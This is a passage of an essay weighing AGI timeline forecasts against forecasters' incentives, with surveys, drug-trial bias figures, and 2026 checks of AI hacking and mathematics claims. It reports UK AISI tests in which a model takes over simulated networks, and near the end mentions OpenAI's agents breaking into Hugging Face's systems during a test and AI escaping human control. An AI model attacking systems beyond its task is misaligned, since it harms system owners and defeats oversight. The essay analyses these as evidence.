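Executives see unreleased models and so may know more than professors, but this hardly helps Ruth, because she can't tell when an executive is using that knowledge. Suppose that he is right 95% of the time when he speaks freely, instead of 80%. His forecast of "near" then moves her estimate to 36% instead of 34%.

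The other reply is that many people in the industry agree. If ten executives say "near" and Ruth multiplies her odds by 1.2 for each of them, she ends up at about 70%. That would be correct if the ten had formed their views, and been affected by their interests, independently of one another. But suppose one pressure acts on them all, such as a stock market that rewards talk of AGI. Three times in four, it makes them all say "near" regardless of what they think, and otherwise each gives an honest opinion that is right 80% of the time. Hearing "near" from all ten should then move Ruth to only about 31%, a smaller shift than one executive's forecast produced. Ten honest but fallible experts would all say "near" only about one time in nine even if "near" were true, so their unanimity suggests that the pressure influenced them.

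Real executives fall between these cases. They compete, and some see different data, but they hire from the same places and raise money from the same investors.

### Where real numbers could come from

Nobody can measure the 0.95 and the 0.80 directly, since AGI will arrive once at most and nobody knows the date. Even the professor's numbers may give a forecast too much weight. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reviewed research showing that experts judge best on repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast AGI get almost no such feedback.

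If the professor were right only 60% of the time, hearing her say "near" would move Ruth's estimate to 39%, and hearing it from an executive who was no better informed would move it to 31%. Learning about his shares would then lower her estimate by 8 points instead of 29. So the less anyone knows about when AGI will come, the less information a forecast loses when the forecaster has a motive.

Researchers can look for signs of a motive in people's past forecasts. They can also compare forecasts from people with different stakes, or look at fields where studies have already measured how much money influences results.

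### The Maes-Garreau test

Forecasters' wish not to die should visibly bias their predictions. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the forecasters' seventieth birthdays. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine turned this into the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, which holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept Maes's data.

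Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on AI predictions. They used 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline, and Armstrong reduced each to a single date for human-level AI, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. For 55 of them, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the date of the forecaster's death. If the law held, the predictions would cluster around those dates.

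The predictions didn't cluster around the forecasters' expected deaths. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. Armstrong and Sotala don't say how many would fall there by chance, but if predictions were spread evenly over the thirty years on each side, about 17% would.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, tested the law another way, using a later version of the same data. If the law were true, older forecasters would predict a much shorter wait for AI, about twenty years at age 60 compared with about fifty at age 30. The correlation between age and predicted wait was -0.017, which is practically zero.

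This is decent evidence that fear of death doesn't determine the dates people predict for human-level AI, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking in general. The law could fail for human-level AI and still hold for mind-copying, because a copied mind might save someone's life and human-level AI by itself wouldn't. The sample is small and covers six decades, some people appear in the data more than once, and Armstrong had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years". Above all, someone who wants to raise money has no reason to pick a date near his own death. AI Impacts suggests testing more broadly whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

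Armstrong and Sotala did find weak evidence of a different tendency, which is to predict human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. About a third of the predictions fell in that range. Such a forecast is convenient for a researcher because the date is near enough to make the work seem important but too distant for anyone to hold the forecast against them during their career.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would have made expert opinion nearly worthless. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, and several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Both men agreed with her. When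 Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field, 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people outside AI and futurism.

Early in 2026, some company leaders expected AGI within one to four years. They may be exaggerating for investors, but most of them will still be in public life when those dates pass, so they can be held to their forecasts.

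### Do people with a stake give earlier dates?

People who work on AGI have staked their careers on it, so a comparison with other researchers gives a rough idea of how much a stake matters. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median date for human-level AI in public predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Median predicted date |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 2033 |
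| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

The 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers may reflect bias, but it could also arise without anyone misstating their views. Suppose 1,000 students guess when AGI will arrive, with an average guess of 2060 and a standard deviation of 20 years, and the 100 with the earliest guesses go to work on it. All 100 would expect AGI by about 2035, although none knew anything the others didn't. Another possibility is that AGI researchers know more about the subject. We can't tell which explanation is right from these data, which cover only people who chose to publish a prediction.

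Surveys that invite people from several fields reduce this problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) put monthly questions to 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, and found no systematic differences between the groups' forecasts. But the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

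This suggests that working in the industry affects a person's forecast much less than leading a company does. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel included few of the people with the most at stake. The comparison also covered questions such as how much electricity AI would use by 2030, and people who agree about that might still disagree about AGI.

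The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy groups, 38 people with excellent forecasting records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above official forecasts. Academic economists don't profit when people believe in AI, so their agreement is some evidence that people expect rapid progress not only because AI companies pay them.

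The newest dates for AGI come from the panel's survey of April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert's date was 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

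The superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts, although most of them don't work in AI. If a stake in the field were making the experts' dates earlier, the superforecasters' dates should have been later. The people behind the panel also have opposing interests. Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, helped pay for it, and one of its authors, Arvind Narayanan, co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

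Differences between groups are also small compared with the effect of question wording. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Someone could therefore mislead the public about timelines through the choice of question, even if none of the experts surveyed were biased.

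Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A shared interest can't explain why they disagree. The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. It also discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text, which shows how hard full independence has become.

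### Drug trials, for scale

Medicine has the best measurements of how financial interests affect published results. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing trials funded by drug or medical device makers with other trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials covered by those papers at more than 8,000.

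Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and for the second as low. Standard checks of method didn't explain the difference, and sponsored trials did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can affect a result, including the choice of question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Most of these could also affect the company reports Ines relies on.

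Newer figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both rates are probably higher than in trials generally, because doctors cite successes more often than failures.

Ruth's example assumes a much larger bias than Cochrane's 1.27. Her executive says "near" in 845 of the 1,000 situations and the professor in 380, so the executive is 2.2 times as likely to say it. If he were only 1.27 times as likely, and otherwise answered as the professor would, he would say "near" with a probability of about 0.83 if it were true and 0.33 if it were false. Hearing him say it would then raise Ruth's estimate from 30% to 52%, which is closer to the 63% she would reach after hearing it from the professor than to the 34%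 she reaches with the original executive. A bias as large as the one in drug research therefore justifies discounting a forecast somewhat, but not ignoring it.

However, an executive's forecast is probably more biased than a drug trial, because an executive speaking on a podcast isn't constrained by a written plan, a control group, patient outcomes or a regulator who may examine the data. On the other hand, some of the 1.27 may not be bias, since companies tend to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

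Researchers can compare sponsored and independent drug trials because most trials declare who paid for them and many test similar drugs in similar ways. AI has no such collection of matched forecasts. The 1.27 figure shows that funding can bias even carefully controlled research, but we can't apply it directly to predictions about AGI.

### The interests of sceptics

People who say AGI is distant have interests as well. Some investors bet against AI. A regulatory filing in November 2025 showed that the fund run by Michael Burry, who predicted the American housing crash, held options that would pay out if shares in Nvidia and Palantir fell. A company that sells accounting software also benefits if its customers don't expect an AI agent to do their books next year.

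Other firms want AI to look powerful but ordinary. Nvidia sells more chips if customers expect great things from AI, and may sell fewer if governments think AI is dangerous enough to restrict. Jensen Huang's comparison of AI to a microwave oven suits that interest. The venture capitalists who fund campaigns against state AI laws have a similar interest, and can praise AI to investors while telling legislators not to worry about it.

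Critics in universities and nonprofits have less money at stake. Bender and Hanna's royalties are tiny compared with the fortunes of Anthropic's founders, so a reader should discount their claims less for financial interest. But they and other critics have reputations to protect. Somebody who has said for ten years that language models lead nowhere will find it painful to admit a mistake, and may get fewer invitations to speak after doing so. Jessica Taylor's point about nonprofits also applies to groups on the critics' side. A group that raises money to fight biased hiring software competes for donors and attention with groups that warn of extinction, so it gains if the public regards extinction as a fantasy.

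Some sceptics have tried to give themselves an incentive to be accurate. In 2022 Gary Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Musk didn't accept, but Marcus had named a date and an amount he was willing to lose if he was wrong, which few people on either side have done.

Suppose Ruth applies the same discount to a critic who is about to publish a book on why AGI is a fantasy. He would say "not near" with probability 0.95 if AGI is not near and 0.80 if it is. Hearing him say it lowers her probability that AGI is near from 30% to about 27%. If he said "near" instead, she should raise it to 63%, as she would for the professor.

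None of these discounts applies to an argument that Ruth can check for herself. To tell whether she is judging the argument or the speaker, she can ask whether the argument would seem more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or from Warren Buffett, a test that Armstrong and Sotala recommend for predictions by non-experts.

### After discounting both sides

If Ruth hears "near" from the executive and "not near" from the critic, the two likelihood ratios cancel and she is back at 30%. Much of the public debate consists of this quarrel, and she has learned nothing from it. She should next look for people who have less at stake, or who have changed their minds to a view that is inconvenient for them.

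Forecasters with less at stake don't support the company leaders' dates, but they do consider AGI a real possibility. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, a 25% chance of it coming by 2039. Together these imply about a one in five chance by 2039. The forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' predictions, was about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, but its questions set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. Sarma and colleagues also warn that on markets where people bet money, wealthy traders with a stake in AI could move the price of a long-range question to influence what others believe.

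80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that all of them shortened their estimates in recent years. 80,000 Hours gives careers advice and comes out of effective altruism, so it is an interested source, but the panel's figures are consistent with its finding. Panel members who answered in both 2025 and 2026 rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

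Agreement among groups with different interests is stronger evidence than agreement among ten executives, because no single motive explains it. But these groups follow the same news and read one another's forecasts, so their views don't shift independently. Forecasters with no stake in the outcome can also underestimate the pace of progress. In spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters expected the best model at the end of the year to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already credited a model with three hours and six minutes.

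## Checking for evidence that does not depend on the companies' word

Claims about what AI can already do are easier to check than the expectations recorded in surveys, because people outside the company can sometimes test them. The value of such a test depends on who chose the task, who gave the tester access to the system and who pays the tester. In 2026 outsiders were able to check two sets of claims that critics had called hype, one about hacking and one about mathematics.

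### Claude Mythos and the British tests

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model was too dangerous to release to the public because of what it could do to other people's software. It offered the model to a group of business partners instead. Thomas Friedman wrote an alarmed column about it in the New York Times, which prompted Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*

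In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." He objected that Anthropic's demonstration was easier than a real attack because a protection called sandboxing was off. He added that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

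The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had early access to Anthropic's model Mythos. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that AISI had given AI models the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems. The article also notes that AISI's task was not to judge Anthropic's motives.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.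 The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

No earlier model had reached the last step, which is the point at which an attacker controls the whole network. This is a reason to doubt that the rise from 16 steps to 22 is only incremental, as Marcus could argue.

He was right that the tests were easier than real life. AISI's network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access. The tests also did not directly check Anthropic's claim that the model beat most experts at finding flaws in software, because AISI used practice targets. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) still thought the results supported Anthropic, and he passed on a remark that the results kept improving as AISI spent more on running the model.

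In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second network, which no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts might have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 on the first network could partly be luck.

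The longer trend in models' hacking ability is firmer evidence. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace. AISI said it couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

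In April AISI already expected that tests on undefended networks would become too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. It planned further tests on hardened networks, with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

These tests are fairly independent, because AISI chose the tasks and the British government paid for the work. But AISI depends on companies for early access, and the government has some reason to stay friendly with Anthropic because the two signed an agreement in February 2025 about using AI in public services. Still, AISI reported in April that Mythos had failed on the second network, and it was open about what its tests left out, though a body that wanted to flatter Anthropic could have omitted both.

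Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Marcus complained in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the scare, the world had not ended, and the company had simply added some guardrails and put the model on sale. This is a fair reason to doubt that the model was ever too dangerous to release, though the guardrails might have made it safe enough. It doesn't undermine AISI's measurements.

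### What OpenAI proved, and what it kept to itself

OpenAI's boldest mathematical claim of the summer was that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which is whether the equations that describe how fluids flow always have smooth solutions. Gebru and Bender's op-ed repeated mathematicians' complaints that such results were less new than they had seemed.

On 11 September, about a week after the Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration that one of them, Terence Tao, published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They objected that AI companies rushed to announce solutions without taking time to cite earlier work or isolate the new ideas, and they worried that a flood of answers would damage the slow work of understanding. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to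 Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

The signatories of the same declaration begin by granting that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They had strong reasons to belittle AI, since they were angry with the companies and their profession's standing was at risk. They were also better able than almost anyone to spot a bad proof. Their admission is therefore stronger evidence of what the models can do than the companies' press releases.

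The computational biologist Lior Pachter agreed with the mathematicians' complaint but not with how they described their own profession. His paper *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026) listed mathematicians whom the profession had treated badly, to show that it had often failed to nurture students and ideas either. Both sides could be right about each other without changing the evidence about AI, because how well mathematicians treat their students doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

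OpenAI released far more results on 6 October, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an unreleased model produced them, using on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company said most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent.

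Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed OpenAI's math release within four days in *On mass-produced math* (2026). By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Proofs for 42% came with a complete version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

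One of the proofs concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It holds that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, where a quantity called the real part equals 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never ruled out a strip of any fixed width before. According to the paper, its contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. A critic could fairly call that unoriginal, but for judging AI's ability, it matters more that nobody had combined the methods this way before.

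A Lean check is unusually independent because anyone can run it, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. But the check doesn't show that the formal statement is the one mathematicians wanted proved. If somebody defines a term wrongly, a flawless proof may establish something trivial. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about the result on the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard library's definition of the function.

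The day after the release, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew the model's architecture, how it was trained, or whether it interacted with Lean while working. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might be a clever combination of Lean and artificial training data with no use outside fields where a computer can check the answer, and the release alone wasn't enough to tell which.

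He also wrote that "we know nothing about the failure rate", which was too strong. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* both reported that OpenAI said it gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published results on about 9% of them. If 63% of those results are full solutions, the model fully solved roughly 234 problems, or 6% of the total. OpenAI's earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, which shows that a rate means little without knowing how hard the problems were.

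Marcus's complaint about methods holds up better. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the model produced a convincing but false proof, or how much work went into filtering those out. These gaps make it harder to predict how the model would perform on other kinds of work, which forecasters need to know.

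The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected to the work itself: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Tao posted it on his blog as a guest contribution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the objection absurd, since mathematicians seldom wait for permission to prove something. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he also said he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expected some once people understood the ideas.

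More checked proofs followed. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version existed the next day. In late November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest routes between the corners of many-sided shapes in high dimensions. The disproof also passed the Lean checker, according to posts by the researchers Sophie Huiberts and Gil Kalai. By then nobody could reasonably dismiss AI's mathematical ability as marketing, whatever they thought of OpenAI's announcements.

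### An independent calculation from a company's own data

METR's most striking finding of the autumn used numbers that only OpenAI could have supplied. Researchers judge a model's pretraining by its loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data, so a lower figure is better.

In November OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on code from its own software. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, its models' perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 14% afterwards.

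Anyone can repeat METR's arithmetic, but OpenAI trained the models, picked the test text, took the measurements and decided to publish them. If OpenAI's numbers were wrong, METR's result would be wrong too. OpenAI had reasons both for and against publishing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of the company, which is a real disadvantage. But OpenAI was also considering a share listing, and investors like to see progress accelerate.

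The pattern may reflect a temporary catch-up rather than a permanent change of speed. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the steep line shows the gains from two years of ordinary research arriving in a few months, and it should flatten. METR's second line covers less than ten months, which is too short to rule this out.

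Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, and publishes Anthropic's loss curve so that outsiders can compare a second company.

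On 5 December, METR discussed why two broader capability indexes did not show the break seen in OpenAI's loss data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but called this only a hypothesis.

METR's tests of models that anyone can use are better evidence, because OpenAI can't choose which results METR sees. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. Progress was therefore quick in 2026 even if one ignores OpenAI's data, but the sevenfold figure applies to one measurement at one company.

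### Scoring predictions

Past forecasts can also be checked without access to a company's secrets. Amodei made a well-known one at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, when he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and that it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve.

The first deadline in Amodei's forecast passed in September 2025. A month later he said AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But he had not limited his forecast to those companies, and in February 2026 Alphabet's finance chief said AI agents wrote about half of Google's code. If Google was that far behind, the rest of the economy had certainly not reached 90%. So Amodei missed the date, though by the end of 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Adding a year or two to his forecast would have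 been more accurate than ignoring it.

The forecast also covered only the writing of code, which is a narrower claim than it sounded. AI can write 90% of the code while people still decide what to build, notice when the customer wanted something else, and take responsibility for the result. A reader who took "90% of code" to mean "90% of programmers' work" would have expected far more layoffs than Amodei had predicted.

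Other predictions had a date or named a task clearly enough to score:

| Who, and when | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong; chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
| Gary Marcus, March 2024 | No huge advance beyond GPT-4 that year, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one | Largely right; OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 |
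| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person, probably within two years | Missed; in April 2026 AI still couldn't do many ordinary jobs |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | In 2026, systems that can work out novel insights | Right, on the evidence of the mathematics |

These predictions are famous ones rather than a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for either side. They do show different kinds of mistake. Musk and Amodei predicted things AI was moving towards but set the dates too early. LeCun named something he thought a method could never do, and it soon did. Marcus did well when he predicted what would not happen within a single year.

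Marcus also made a longer bet that is not yet due. When he offered Musk $100,000 in 2022, he listed five things that he expected AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
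- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would lose if AI managed three of the tasks. His prediction about the last one already looks doubtful, since OpenAI had its proof about waves formalized in Lean within a day. But Marcus specified arbitrary proofs, which is a harder test than proofs a company selects. The kitchen task needs a robot, and success in mathematics is little evidence of when a robot will be able to do it.

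Bender and Koller's octopus argument also implies a prediction, though without a date. A system that learns only from the form of language should fail at open problems, because their solutions can't have been in its training text. OpenAI's model solved hundreds of them. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the argument was wrong or the model learned from more than form. The missing information matters as much to the critics' argument as to the company's.

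### From ability to date

People who accept all these results can still disagree widely about dates. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, consider it a transformative technology, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will determine how quickly AI changes society.

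Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but the drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. They don't treat the trials as fixed, and ask which parts of testing could safely be sped up. Their argument builds on a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. Owners had to redesign their buildings before electricity was much better than steam.

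Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Most tests of whether AI can improve itself use tasks with checkable answers, as do tests that involve a Lean proof or a simulated network. An AI could do well on all of them and still have poor judgement about which research is worth doing.

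Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support of a different kind. Epoch looked for faster progress around the time developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning, and found it on three of four measures. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allowed a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their training on conditions like these. If that is why progress did not speed up there, recent fast progress in some fields is a poor guide to fields where nobody has set up the training.

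This evidence has limits too. Reviewers reject many papers by people, so the result would be more informative if compared with the rejection rate for human researchers given the same time and money. It also comes from agents available by the summer, and models have improved since. Kapoor and colleagues announced their argument together with a new nonprofit that will study bottlenecks, so Jessica Taylor's point about donors applies to them too.

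How much bottlenecks matter depends on what the forecast is about. They are a strong reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals and courts by 2028, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI company will have an Automated Coder by then, because the company can adopt its own software as soon as it works, without asking a regulator or retraining a profession. The AI Futures Project's forecast about white-collar work likewise concerns when AI will be *able* to do the work, so it could be right even if offices went on employing people for years after that date.

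Slow adoption is even less reassuring about the timing premise. A dangerous ability can cause harm as soon as an AI that has it is connected to the outside world. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, before anyone had decided to use them for such work. The gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones is therefore more relevant to that premise than how quickly institutions adopt AI, since an AI that can't plan well without a clear signal of success would find it harder to escape human control for long. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, so outsiders will be able to see whether the reviewers still say no.
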